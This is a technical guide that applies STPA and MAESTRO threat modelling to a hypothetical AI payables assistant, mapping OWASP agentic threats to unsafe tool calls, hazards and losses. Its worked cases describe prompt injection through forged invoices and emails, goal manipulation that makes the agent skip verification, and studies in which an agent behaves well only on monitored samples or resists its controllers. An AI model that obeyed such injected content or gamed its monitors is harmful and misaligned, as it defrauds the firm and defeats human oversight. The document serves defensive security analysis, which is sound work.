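| Payables staff | Assistant, supplier records | Approve an invoice; confirm or correct bank details; stop the assistant | The assistant's answers; calls from suppliers |
| Assistant | Payment schedule, supplier records, outgoing email, its own notes | The six tool calls | Tool results, including emails and documents |
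| Payment software | Payments | Accept or reject a payment; send due payments to the bank | The amount of each payment; the bank's confirmation |

The assistant is both a controller and something that the staff control. A schedule_payment call is a command, and the email that read_mail returns is feedback. Permissions, such as the 20,000 euro limit, restrict commands.

A controller acts on its process model, which is its representation of the process it controls. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, describes a general controller that interprets feedback, updates its process model and then chooses a command. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, shut down the engines because its process model wrongly indicated that the craft had landed.

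The assistant's process model includes which account belongs to which supplier and which invoices are due. It also includes saved notes, so write_memory, unlike the other five tools, lets the assistant change its own process model for later runs. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) similarly treats an agent's memory and tool outputs as parts of the feedback loop that change together with the system the agent controls.

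### Where threat entries land

The table places six of OWASP's entries on both diagrams. Huang names threats differently, so the layers here are based on a comparison of the descriptions.

| Threat entry | MAESTRO layer | Place in the control structure |
|---|---|---|
| T1 memory poisoning | Layer 2, which holds the notes | The assistant's process model |
| T2 tool misuse | Layer 7 | A command from the assistant |
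| T3 privilege compromise | Layer 7 or cross-layer | A limit on commands, and the administrator who sets it |
| T8 untraceability | Layer 7, with the logs in layer 5 | Missing feedback to the staff |
| T15 human manipulation | Layer 7, with no close match | False feedback to the staff |
| T17 supply chain | Layer 3 or cross-layer | No single place |

T15 is easier to place in the control structure. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker makes an AI office assistant replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's own, and the user, not the assistant, then makes the transfer. In the control structure, this is false feedback followed by an unsafe command from the user.

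The layers suit T17 better. A harmful software library could affect the assistant, the payment software or both, and a control structure doesn't show which libraries each one uses.

### Following a forged invoice through both diagrams

Suppose an email arrives with an invoice for 15,000 euros that appears to come from a real supplier, but the account number on the invoice belongs to a fraudster.

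In the layered diagram, the email enters through the mailbox in layer 7. Software in layer 3 adds it to the model's input, the model in layer 1 reads it, and the layer 3 software then sends a tool call to the payment software in layer 7. From this path, the analyst can list where controls could go, such as a mail filter or a check on outgoing calls.

The layered diagram also shows what the components share. All six tools use one service account, so a stolen password would give an attacker access to both the mailbox and the payments. If the firm keeps its run logs on the assistant's server, someone who breaks into that server could schedule a payment and delete the evidence. Neither problem would appear in the control structure, which doesn't show logins or servers.

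The layers don't explain why the payment goes through, since every component works as intended. The control structure gives a better account:

1. read_mail returns the forged invoice as feedback.
2. The assistant's process model changes, and it now takes the fraudster's account to be the supplier's.
3. The assistant calls schedule_payment with that account number.
4. The payment software compares the amount with the limit and accepts the payment. This is H1, a payment on the schedule to an account the supplier did not give.
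5. The assistant tells the staff that it has scheduled the supplier's payment.

At each step, the analyst looks for feedback that could have revealed the mistake. The payment software receives an amount but no verified account number to compare with the one in the tool call. The staff rely on the assistant's answer, which repeats the error. The first independent sign of trouble is a phone call from the real supplier, probably after the money has gone.

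The firm could add the missing feedback by having the payment software compare each account number with the supplier's record. But the assistant is permitted to call both update_vendor and schedule_payment, so it can change the record before scheduling the payment, and the comparison will pass. OWASP warns about such chains of calls. The comparison is reliable only if the verified details are stored where the assistant can't change them.

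Another remedy is a rule about the order of calls, such as blocking payment to a supplier whose bank details have changed until the staff have confirmed them. Doshi and colleagues propose enforcing such rules in software outside the agent, which checks every tool call before it runs. They tested the idea on a formal model of their calendar agent's tool use. Without rules, the software analysing the model quickly found sequences of calls that leaked private data in an email. After the rules were added, it found no leaks in the sequences it explored, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. The test covered combinations of calls that a review of each tool would miss, although it tested the logic rather than a working agent.

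The control structure also shows that the staff and the assistant both control the supplier records. An employee might correct an account number after a phone call, and the assistant might then find the old email and change the number back. Both changes would be reasonable given the information each had. Thomas's diagram of possible causes includes such conflicts between controllers.

H1 can also arise without a forged email. Thomas sorts causal scenarios into four classes by where the fault lies in the loop, and each class suggests a different cause of H1.

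| Where the fault lies | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller's decision, although the feedback was correct | The supplier's record shows the right account, but the assistant uses an old one from a saved note |
| The feedback | Someone has mistyped the account number in the record, and search results repeat it |
| The path from the controller to the process | The assistant gives the right number, but an altered schedule_payment tool sends a different one |
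| The controlled process | The payment software receives the right number, but someone with a stolen password changes the payment afterwards |

### The arguments for each method

OWASP gives two reasons for not following a full threat-modelling method in its catalogue. Such methods "can impose cognitive barriers" that put off newcomers, and MAESTRO also covers traditional machine-learning and application threats, while OWASP wanted to concentrate on agents. OWASP still recommends that readers choose a method that suits their organisation. The second reason does not apply to the payables firm, which has to worry about stolen passwords as well as prompt injection.

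Huang argues that older methods don't cover what is new about agents. STRIDE, for example, is Microsoft's list of six threat categories, including tampering and denial of service. Huang considers it a good starting point but says it leaves out poisoned training data, unpredictable autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents. MAESTRO adds these, and the analyst looks for threats within each layer and then across layers. Leath and Huang (2026) also argue, in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, that firms already have agents in production without threat models for them, and that the layers give security teams a map of where attacks could come from.

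*Case Studies*, part of an online guide to MAESTRO, applies the layers to an agent that handles employees' expense claims. It draws on OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), and its scenarios are hypothetical. In the most dangerous one, the model invents an expense rule, a document search returns text that seems to support the rule, and the agent approves the claim. Someone who examined the model, the documents and the tools separately could easily miss this. The guide uses its own threat numbers, so its T16 is inconsistent treatment of identical claims, whereas T16 in OWASP's version 1.1 is protocol abuse.

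Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, argues for tracing control loops in a fixed order and reports that the four-class approach has found previously overlooked scenarios in every trial so far, with applications in nuclear power, aviation, cars and software. The approach also helps reviewers spot gaps. Its drawbacks are that it has more rules and takes longer to learn, and it is unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer.

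All of these assessments come from people promoting their own methods, and none compares MAESTRO with STPA. Thomas's slides are older than MAESTRO, and Huang's review of six existing methods leaves out STPA. The forged invoice suggests that the methods are complementary, but one invented example is weak evidence.

### Published control structures

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) draws a control structure for an imagined intelligence agency. The agency's AI agent reads the chats of terrorism suspects and flags any that suggest a bomb plot. Human controllers can change the terms the agent looks for, update it or take it out of operation. Their feedback comes from samples of flagged and unflagged chats and from other intelligence about threats.

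The analysis produced scenarios for every part of the loop. The controllers might miscalculate the error rate from their samples, or take so long to approve an update that suspects have already changed their code words. Their corrections might also make things worse. In one scenario, they order the agent to flag a common term every time it appears. The agent doesn't comply because the false alarms would overwhelm the people who check them, but the controllers force the change through. In another scenario, the agent predicts which chats the controllers will sample and behaves well only on those.

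The second source of feedback is the most useful feature for the payables firm. Other intelligence can reveal a plot that the agent failed to flag, even if the samples look fine. Without going through the assistant, the payables staff could get a similar check by comparing bank statements with details confirmed by suppliers.

The example has limits as a template. In it, the agent is only part of the controlled process and gives no commands of its own, whereas the payables assistant schedules payments. Barrett and colleagues also excluded malicious people and interactions between several agents, so the example doesn't show how an attack would move through the diagram. They didn't compare STPA with other methods, and they note that no technique can guarantee finding every hazard.

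Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, applied STPA to a tool that uses language models to draft hazard analyses. The tool follows fixed steps, so it isn't an agent in the full sense, but its control structure combines a model and an engineer with three automatic checks: a set of validators, a component that compares several models' answers and a gate that controls exports. The analysis found hazards such as an unlogged model call, a report emailed with unresolved errors and a tampered system description that steers the results.

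One of the resulting controls, the export gate, blocks PDF files and emails while errors remain, unless the engineer records a reason for overriding it. The engineer can always read the draft. The payables firm could similarly let the assistant prepare any payment and hold it in the payment software until the checks pass.

Tetteh and colleagues also tested whether models could derive the tool's eight governance rules from its design. A strong pair of models recovered all eight and a weaker pair recovered three, judged by matching word patterns in the output. When an analyst uses a model to draft a control structure, a short list of findings isn't a sign that the system is safe.

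### Using both diagrams

A layered list is quick to make and helps the analyst remember components, so it is a sensible place to start. The control structure is better for working out how a hazard could arise.

1. Go through the seven layers and list every component, with its owner, its login and the machine it runs on.
2. Mark whatever several components share, such as the service account or the server.
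3. Draw the control structure and check it against the list. Each component should be a controller, part of a controlled process or a path for commands or feedback. If it is none of these, write down why it is missing.
4. Start from each hazard and trace backwards to the commands that could create it, the controllers that give them and the feedback those controllers rely on.
5. Place the relevant threat entries on the commands, feedback, process models and limits along that path, ready for translation into unsafe actions.
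6. Return to the shared components and work out which commands and feedback would become unreliable together if an attacker controlled one of them.

Too much detail makes the analysis a lot of work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items in an analysis can grow exponentially. The four controllers above give 13 commands, so checking each command for the four ways it could be unsafe means up to 52 questions, before anyone considers contexts or causes. Thomas recommends starting with a few broad scenarios and adding detail only where they don't lead to a solution. The following signs suggest that a diagram needs more detail.

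| Diagram | Sign that it is too coarse | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | One item, "tools", covers both reading mail and making payments | List each tool with its permissions |
| Layers | Nobody can say which login a component uses | Add logins and machines to the list |
| Control structure | An arrow has a label such as "manages payments" | Name each command separately |
| Control structure | The assistant and the payment limit are in the same box | Separate them, to show whether the limit works outside the model |
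| Control structure | A controller has no feedback | Ask the people who do the work whether the feedback is missing from the drawing or from the system |
| Control structure | Nobody on it can change the model or add a tool | Add that person, the command and the feedback they would need |

The last sign is easy to overlook because a diagram shows the system at one moment. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) addresses this with a constraint that safeguards must always match the capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The payables administrator can change the model but receives only a monthly total of payments, which wouldn't reveal such a mismatch. Before changing the model, the administrator would need results from testing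 the new one with the firm's own tools and limits.

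## From a threat entry to an unsafe action and a loss

A crosswalk is a table that links threat entries to unsafe actions, hazards and losses. An analyst can start one once the losses, the hazards and the control structure exist, because every row refers to them. Each entry then goes through eight steps:

1. Check the entry's preconditions. If the agent lacks one, drop the entry and write down what is missing.
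2. Find where the entry acts on the control structure. It may affect a command, some feedback, a limit, a process model or the way a controller makes decisions.
3. List the tool calls that it can influence from there.
4. Ask STPA's four questions about each call. Could a hazard follow if the agent withholds the call, makes it, makes it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon or continues it too long?
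5. Write down each unsafe action with its context and without naming an attacker.
6. Link the unsafe action to a hazard, and the hazard to a loss.
7. Record the threat entry as one causal scenario for the unsafe action.
8. Look for further causal scenarios that involve no attacker.

Dropping irrelevant threats early saves a lot of work. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) excludes threats aimed at tool calling when an agent has no tools. Its test of a research assistant used 21 attacks for each of 22 threats and ran each attack five times. That took 2,310 runs, and each irrelevant threat would have added another 105.

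For the payables assistant, the analyst has already used OWASP's six questions to rule out T12, T13 and T14, and can also drop T11 and perhaps T16. Dropped entries stay in the crosswalk with the reasons for dropping them.

### Goal manipulation in the payables assistant

T6, goal manipulation, is a good example because it can affect almost everything an agent does. OWASP describes it as attackers redirecting an agent's objectives and reasoning, and gives five scenarios. The scenarios have different preconditions, so the analyst checks each one.

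| Scenario | What happens | Payables assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual plan injection | An attacker adds small sub-goals over time | Possible, if emails over several months lead to saved notes |
| Direct plan injection | An attacker tells the agent to ignore its instructions and chain tools | Possible only for someone who can give the assistant tasks, such as an employee |
| Indirect plan injection | A tool's output contains hidden instructions | Possible, through any email or document |
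| Reflection loop trap | An attacker triggers endless self-analysis | Possible, if an invoice keeps the model rechecking its totals |
| Meta-learning vulnerability injection | An attacker manipulates the way the agent improves itself | Dropped, because the assistant doesn't train on its own runs |

Suppose a supplier's email gives new bank details and says the finance director wants every invoice paid the same day, with any checks done later. OWASP gives a similar example, in which injected text leads an expense-claims agent to put speed ahead of verification.

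The assistant's process model may still be correct. The assistant can pay even when its input includes a record showing that staff haven't verified the new details. The email has changed what Leveson and Thomas call the control algorithm, the way a controller chooses its commands. Memory poisoning (T1), by contrast, would give the assistant false facts. Every later choice depends on the goal, so T6 can affect how the assistant uses all six tools.

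The fifth step is where an analyst is most likely to go wrong. Here are four ways to describe the same event:

| Draft | Assessment |
|---|---|
| An attacker tricks the assistant into paying a fraudster | Names one cause and leaves out the context |
| The assistant schedules a payment because it wrongly believes the details are verified | Gives a belief where the context should be |
| The assistant schedules a payment that results in fraud | Gives the outcome where the context should be |
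| The assistant calls schedule_payment before staff have verified the supplier's new bank details | Usable, and leads to H1 |

Leveson and Thomas warn that the context should describe the actual state of affairs, not beliefs or outcomes. This is useful in practice because the last draft converts directly into a rule: the assistant must not schedule a payment to new bank details until staff have verified them. Payment software can check whether a verification exists, but it can't check the model's beliefs or whether an attacker is involved.

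H1, a scheduled payment to an account the supplier did not give, leads to L1 and L4. The analyst records T6 as one causal scenario for the unsafe action, describing the whole path from the email to the payment. Recording only "forged email" would not be enough, since Leveson and Thomas consider listing single factors the most common mistake at this stage. For security, they add only the question of how an adversary could cause the same fault, for example by injecting, faking or blocking information.

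Other scenarios for the same unsafe action need no adversary:

- The firm's standing instructions tell the assistant to avoid late payments but don't say that verification comes first.
- A supplier has two accounts. Staff verify one, and the record then marks the whole supplier as verified.
- An employee writes "all checked" about one supplier, and the assistant applies it to another.

The case of the supplier with two accounts shows why the eighth step should be done even when a control already seems adequate. A rule in the payment software that requires a verification mark would stop the payment in the T6 scenario. The same rule would allow the payment in the two-account case because the mark is present but covers the wrong account, so the firm needs to verify each account rather than each supplier.

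### The grid of 24 cells

Six tools and four questions make a grid of 24 cells, and threat T6 fills nine of them. The assistant is the controller in every cell, and each filled cell gives the context that makes the tool call unsafe.

| Tool | Not given | Given | Mistimed or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_mail | Empty: only informs later calls | Empty: only informs later calls | Empty: only informs later calls | Empty: single act |
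| search_files | Empty: only informs later calls | Empty: only informs later calls | Empty: only informs later calls | Empty: single act |
| update_vendor | Staff have verified new details that are not yet in the record (H3) | The new details differ from those that staff verified (H3) | Staff have not yet verified the new details (H3) | Empty: single act |
| schedule_payment | An approved invoice is about to fall due (H4) | The supplier did not give the account number (H1) | Staff have not yet verified the supplier's new details (H1) | Empty: single act |
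| send_email | Empty: no hazard depends on a missing email | The message contains confidential data and the address is outside the firm (H2) | Empty: such a message is unsafe at any time | Empty: single act |
| write_memory | Empty: nothing the firm relies on exists only in a note | The note contains a standing instruction that staff did not give (H1 to H4) | The note contains new bank details that staff have not yet verified (H1, H3) | Empty: single act |

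Six of the fifteen empty cells are in the last column, because none of the tool calls has a duration. Another six belong to read_mail and search_files, which change nothing outside the run. If the assistant fails to read an approved invoice, the harm comes from the payment it then doesn't schedule, so the missed reading is a causal scenario for the missed payment. An analyst could reasonably fill the reading cells instead. Leveson and Thomas say that treating a command as feedback usually makes little difference, since analysts find the same scenarios when they look for causes. A saved note gets its own cells because it outlasts the run, which gives staff a separate chance to find and delete it.

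A blank cell could mean that the analyst found no hazard or never looked, so each one needs a reason that a reviewer can challenge. For example, the reason for leaving the write_memory cell empty stops being true if staff start using notes to put suppliers on hold. The hazard analysis tool that Tetteh and colleagues built creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of error. Its language model must fill each slot with an unsafe action or a justification for not listing one, so no slot stays blank, although what the model enters may still be wrong.

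### All seventeen entries

The table gives one typical unsafe action and one loss for each entry in version 1.1 of OWASP's catalogue. For the entries that the payables assistant doesn't currently need, it shows what could happen if the missing precondition were met.

| Entry | Where it acts | Typical unsafe action | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 memory poisoning | The assistant's process model | The assistant schedules a payment to an account in an old note that the supplier did not give | L1 |
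| T2 tool misuse | A command from the assistant | The assistant emails a supplier's contract to a stranger | L2 |
| T3 privilege compromise | The limit on commands | The assistant schedules a payment above its usual limit to an account the supplier did not give | L1 |
| T4 resource overload | The assistant's capacity to process feedback | The assistant does not schedule an approved payment before the due date | L4 |
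| T5 cascading hallucinations | The assistant's process model | The assistant enters bank details that appear in no document | L3 |
| T6 goal manipulation | The assistant's choice of commands | The assistant schedules a payment before staff have verified new bank details | L1 |
| T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The assistant's choice of commands | The assistant schedules a payment before staff have verified new bank details | L1 |
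| T8 untraceability | Feedback to the staff | Staff restart the assistant while supplier records still contain false details | L1 |
| T9 identity spoofing | The path from the assistant to the payment software | None by the assistant: the payment software accepts a payment that the assistant never requested | L1 |
| T10 overwhelmed human reviewers | The staff's decisions | Staff confirm bank details that the supplier did not give | L1 |
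| T11 unexpected code execution (if a tool runs code) | A command from the assistant | The assistant runs a script that deletes supplier records | L3 |
| T12 poisoned agent communication (if there are several agents) | Feedback from one agent to another | A payment agent schedules a payment to an account that the invoice does not show | L1 |
| T13 rogue agents (if there are several agents) | An extra controller | A second agent overwrites bank details that staff have verified | L3 |
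| T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems (if there are several agents) | Delegation between agents | A payment agent schedules a payment that no agent has checked | L1 |
| T15 human manipulation | Feedback to the staff | Staff make a transfer to an account the supplier did not give | L1 |
| T16 protocol abuse (if tools use such a protocol) | The connection between the assistant and its tools | The assistant passes supplier data to a tool that an outsider runs | L2 |
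| T17 supply chain | No single place | The assistant copies supplier correspondence to an outside address | L2 |

T9 differs from the other entries because the assistant does nothing unsafe. Leveson and Thomas allow for this case, in which a hazard arises when the controlled process responds to a command that the controller never gave. An analyst who looked only for unsafe tool calls would not link T9 to a loss.

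The table works as an index. Ten of the seventeen rows end in L1 and only one in L4, but this partly reflects the choice of examples. T6's row lists L1, for example, but the grid shows that T6 can lead to all four losses.

### Checking the links both ways

A threat entry can lead to several unsafe actions, some of which may also appear under other entries. Paying before verification appears under both T6 and T7, and would also appear under T1 if it resulted from a false note that staff had checked the details. The crosswalk therefore needs a row for each link between an entry and an unsafe action. With one row per entry, an analyst might mark T6 as dealt with after fixing payments, while eight other cells are still open.

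Attacks under one label can also need different defences. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) mapped five documented attacks to OWASP's list for language-model applications and to MITRE ATLAS. Attacks with the same OWASP label fell on different layers of the survey's own framework, and their defences didn't overlap. Five attacks are a small sample, and another set of layers might divide them differently. But T6 shows the same pattern, since a spending limit wouldn't stop an injected instruction to email contracts.

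The first check is whether each relevant entry leads to a loss. If one doesn't, the analyst may have overlooked an indirect effect, as with T8, where missing records matter because of what staff do next. A hazard may also be missing from the list. Leveson and Thomas recommend looking for a missing hazard whenever an unsafe action doesn't lead to any listed hazard.

The payables example has such a gap. Its equivalent of the 500-seat booking in OWASP's tool misuse entry (T2) is a 15,000-euro payment for an approved invoice of 1,500 euros. The money goes to the right supplier's account on time, the supplier's record is correct and no data leaves the firm, so none of the four hazards has occurred. The firm therefore adds H5, a scheduled payment larger than the approved invoice, and widens L1 to money paid to the wrong party or in the wrong amount. H5 belongs in the cell for schedule_payment under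 "Given", which already has an entry, so the grid still has nine filled cells.

In the second check, the analyst works back from losses to entries. For L4, late payments, the analyst traces through H4 to the unsafe actions that could lead to the loss. One is that staff stop the assistant halfway through a batch of invoices, perhaps to install an update. None of the seventeen entries describes this. The analyst writes "no entry" in the row but keeps the unsafe action, because it would still make the supplier's payment late.

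### Starting from losses or from attacks

Safety and security specialists disagree about whether to start from threats or losses. Young and Leveson (2013) argued for starting from losses in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, which introduced STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA to security. They wanted analysts to focus less on threats as the immediate cause of a loss and more on the system structure that lets a threat succeed. Security, operations and domain experts do the analysis together, working from the top down. A firm usually has only a few losses it can't accept, but many possible attackers and methods to consider. It can also redesign its own system but has little influence over who attacks it.

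*Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) cites a finding by Torkildson, Li and Johnsen that STPA-Sec can overlook essential security issues. They recommended combining it with threat models based on data flows. The paper also criticizes STPA-Sec for supporting only security goals related to safety. That limit would restrict a payables team, but the 2018 handbook by Leveson and Thomas explicitly allows losses such as leaked information.

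Two studies of vehicles reach similar conclusions. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) cites an automotive case study in which STPA-Sec worked best at the concept stage of design but was not sufficient on its own. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) describes a comparison in which STPA-Sec was stronger on social and organisational aspects than CHASSIS, a method based on information flows and attackers' possible activities. All of this work predates agents built on language models.

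As a rough test on the payables assistant, the table compares what an analyst would probably find by tracing back from the original four losses with what the seventeen entries suggest.

| Problem | Starting from losses | Starting from the entries |
|---|---|---|
| A forged invoice | Found | Found, through T2 |
| A mistyped account number | Found | Missed |
| Staff stop a run halfway through a batch | Found | Missed |
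| Staff and the assistant undo each other's corrections | Found | Missed |
| An overpayment to the right supplier | Found only if the analyst considers wrong amounts | Found, through T2 |
| A stolen service account password | Easy to miss, because the control structure doesn't show logins | Found, through T9 |
| A harmful software update | Easy to miss, because the control structure doesn't show libraries | Found, through T17 |

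The overpayment is weak evidence for the catalogue. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider excessive and insufficient values for any command that includes an amount, and someone who followed that advice would have found it without OWASP. The password and the software update are better evidence for the critics. An analyst could find both by asking how a command might change on its way to the payment software, but would have to think of them unprompted.

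Starting from losses still seems the better default. The missed problems in the right-hand column include ordinary events that probably happen more often than attacks, and an analyst can't decide which attacks matter without a list of losses. Threat catalogue entries are most useful once the analyst has listed the unsafe actions, because they can then suggest causes and help check for missing hazards. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the example is invented and the person who filled in the table knew both methods.

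### A disclosure that needed no attacker

Doshi and colleagues started from losses and derived enforceable rules for their calendar agent, which disclosed a medical appointment in an email to coworkers. The agent has three tools: list_events, update_event and send_email. It asked the user before moving the work meeting, and the user agreed.

The user's approval didn't help because it covered only the new time, not the wording of the email. An attack catalogue wouldn't have helped much either. The closest OWASP entry, T7, covers agents that misinterpret their goals or deceive, but this agent had moved the meeting as agreed.

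Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA's first step by listing the people affected and what each of them values. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at the meeting value timely notice, so a delay in hearing about changes is also a loss. This led to two requirements:

- Notification emails contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it.
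- Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies everyone else attending.

The two requirements are in tension. An agent that never sends email would satisfy the privacy requirement but fail the other, so the analysis has to cover calls the agent withholds as well as calls it makes.

A language model might interpret these sentences differently from one run to the next, so Doshi and colleagues turned them into specifications that software can check. For privacy, event details must be withheld from people who aren't attending, anything derived from private data is at least as private, and every send_email call must leave out data that the recipient isn't allowed to see. For notification, each update_event call must lead directly to one email to every attendee. Software outside the agent would then apply four kinds of rule, which also suit the payables assistant.

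| Rule | Calendar agent | Payables assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist: always refuse | Private data goes into an email | Contract text goes into an email to anyone except the supplier concerned |
| Mustlist: always require | An email to each attendee after an update | A scheduled payment for each approved invoice before it falls due |
| Allowlist: permit without asking | The first confirmation email to each attendee after an update | A payment of the approved amount to a verified account |
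| Confirmation: ask a person | The user wants private information in an email | A supplier has asked for payment to a new account |

The rules depend on labels, because software can block private data only if that data is labelled private. MCP currently offers only optional hints, so Doshi and colleagues propose requiring labels on every tool that state what it can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. Information labelled "unsure" could trigger a question to the user.

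They wrote the formal model for their test in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length for one that breaks a stated condition. The model contained the tools, the messages, their labels and a definition of a leak.

With the rules in place the analyser found no leaks, but it would miss any that need a longer sequence than it searched. The result also assumes correct labels, so an appointment wrongly marked as public could still reach colleagues. Doshi and colleagues list as future work an engine that intercepts real tool calls, trials on more tools, and measurements of how often confirmation requests tire users out. They also limit their claims to agents with a narrow task, because it is hard to write precise requirements for an agent that can do anything. The payables assistant's task is narrow enough to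 fall within that limit.

### STPA studies of frontier AI

Other researchers have applied STPA to the most capable AI systems, mainly to study loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop a system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* found that the method can identify causes that unstructured approaches may miss. Barrett and colleagues wrote prompts to help analysts look for such causes in the controller, the controlled process and the connections between them.

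*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* used public documents to examine a coding agent inside a generic AI company. One unsafe action it identifies is a stop command that arrives after the agent has already produced harmful output. The oversight team may correctly decide to stop the agent but act too late because approval takes time or an alert sits in a queue. The payables staff have the same problem if they learn of a wrong payment after the bank has sent the money.

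The study combined STPA with two other methods. One, for finding gaps in an organisation's plans, showed that published safety frameworks name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody with matching authority to reduce it. The other, for tracing how everyday variations add up, showed how safeguards could weaken together over months as people make exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything and review more changes in the same time. STPA's grid has no obvious cell for this drift, since each decision may look reasonable at the time.

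None of these studies shows that STPA has prevented an accident with an AI system. The results also depend on who does the analysis. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. When Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool with models from five vendors, it listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. A reviewer should judge a crosswalk by its reasons and links, because a long list may only divide the actions more finely.

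The loss-of-control study also leaves its findings unranked, because public documents contain too little information about how often failures happen and how serious they are. The payables firm, however, knows its payment limits, its suppliers and how quickly its bank can recall a transfer, and it can use this information to decide which of the nine filled cells to deal with first.

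## Tool misuse entries

Threat entries on tool misuse cover correctly formed calls that the agent has permission to make, but that are dangerous because of their values, their circumstances or the calls that came before them. For example, the payment software accepts a schedule_payment call if the supplier exists, the account number has the right format and the amount is below 20,000 euros, even if the details came from a forged invoice.

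### What the entries cover

T2 covers misuse by an attacker, and OWASP warns that chains of seemingly legitimate actions make this misuse hard to detect. ASI02 is broader, since Microsoft includes ambiguous instructions among its causes, and these can come from a well-meaning employee. An analyst should cite ASI02 rather than T2 for a failure caused by such an instruction.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a tool that accepts plain-language requests, such as one to clean out old items and provide a summary. An attacker's input makes the agent treat valid records as old, delete them, and then send the affected data outside the organisation. Every step stays within policy. A permission system can establish that the agent may delete records, but it has no definition of "old" to check them against.

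MITRE divides tool misuse by what the attacker does with the tools. *AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0053) covers any use of an agent's tools by an adversary, including tools that the adversary couldn't reach directly. *Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0101) covers using tools that can change or delete data. The payables assistant has no delete tool, but update_vendor can overwrite correct bank details.

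MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086) describes data leaving inside the parameters of a seemingly legitimate call. The agent can send the data by email or put it in a document, a customer record or an image that the adversary can read. If the payables assistant's schedule_payment tool accepts a free-text payment reference, the payee will receive that text, so H2 (a message addressed outside the firm contains confidential data) should cover payment references.

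### Three types of misuse and a missing call

The first three of OWASP's six scenarios for T2 each show a different type of misuse. The other three mainly describe how the attacker gets in, which is through memory, a document index, or a prompt injection that ends in a malicious command, and any type of misuse could follow. The table adds a fourth type, a tool call that never happens, because none of the six scenarios describes one.

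| Type | OWASP's scenario | Unsafe action in the payables assistant | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | A booking agent reserves 500 seats instead of one | The assistant calls schedule_payment with an account number the supplier did not give | H1 |
| Wrong parameter | The same | The assistant calls update_vendor with bank details that differ from those staff verified | H3 |
| Harmful combination | A customer service agent extracts customer records and emails them out | The assistant calls send_email to a stranger with text from a contract that search_files returned | H2 |
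| Harmful repetition | A document system mass-distributes malicious files | The assistant calls schedule_payment for an invoice that already has a full payment on the schedule | H5 |
| Missing call | None | The assistant does not call schedule_payment for an approved invoice before its due date | H4 |

The STPA grid needs no extra column for repetition, because the second payment is an ordinary "given" action and the first payment is part of its context. Repetition does show a weakness in H5, which the firm defined as a scheduled payment larger than the approved invoice. If the agent schedules two payments of 1,500 euros for one invoice of 1,500 euros, H5 doesn't cover the error because neither payment is larger than the invoice. A better wording for H5 is that the payments scheduled for an invoice add up to more than the approved amount.

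None of the firm's hazards covers OWASP's repetition scenario. The assistant could send a phishing message to all 1,200 suppliers without disclosing anything confidential or affecting a payment. The suppliers would bear the harm, so the firm's managers have to decide whether harm to suppliers is an unacceptable loss. If it is, the analysis needs a separate hazard for it.

Repetition can also happen without an attacker. Galileo's *OWASP ASI02* uses the term "loop amplification" for an agent that repeats tool calls without limit, and gives the example of an AI ordering system that went wrong over water glasses without being hacked. In the payables assistant, repeating the same file search does no direct damage, but it leads to a missed payment and H4 if it uses up the time available for processing invoices.

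Attack descriptions rarely include omissions, but *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one from a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan. A user asks an assistant for urgent emails, and a fake marketing message leads the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The assistant makes only one trivial tool call, and the user misses the deadline because the summary omits the email.

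Software that inspects tool calls can't catch a missing payment, because there is no call to inspect. The firm needs a check that runs on a schedule. Each morning, the payment software could list every approved invoice that is due within three working days and has no payment scheduled. The list should come from the staff's record of approvals, since the assistant's own list could be missing the same invoices.

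### Writing a context that a test can use

A tester cannot check whether "the assistant pays the wrong account" until someone defines "wrong". A testable context specifies which record to use, what to compare with it and when. For H1, the context could be that the assistant calls schedule_payment with an account number that differs, at the time of the call, from the one staff most recently verified for that supplier. The payment software can check this without any information about the model or the email that influenced it.

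Suppose staff verified account A for a supplier in January and replaced it with account B in June. In July, the tester tries five calls.

| Account in the call | Circumstances | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| B | The amount matches the approved invoice | Accept |
| C | The number appears only in an email | Reject |
| D | Staff verified the number for a different supplier | Reject |
| A | The supplier no longer uses the account | Reject |
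| B | The amount is ten times the approved invoice | Accept under this rule, reject under the rule for H5 |

Cases like the fourth call are easy to miss when the context is vague. H1 concerns an account "the supplier did not give", but the supplier did once give account A, so the firm should read H1 as referring to the supplier's current account.

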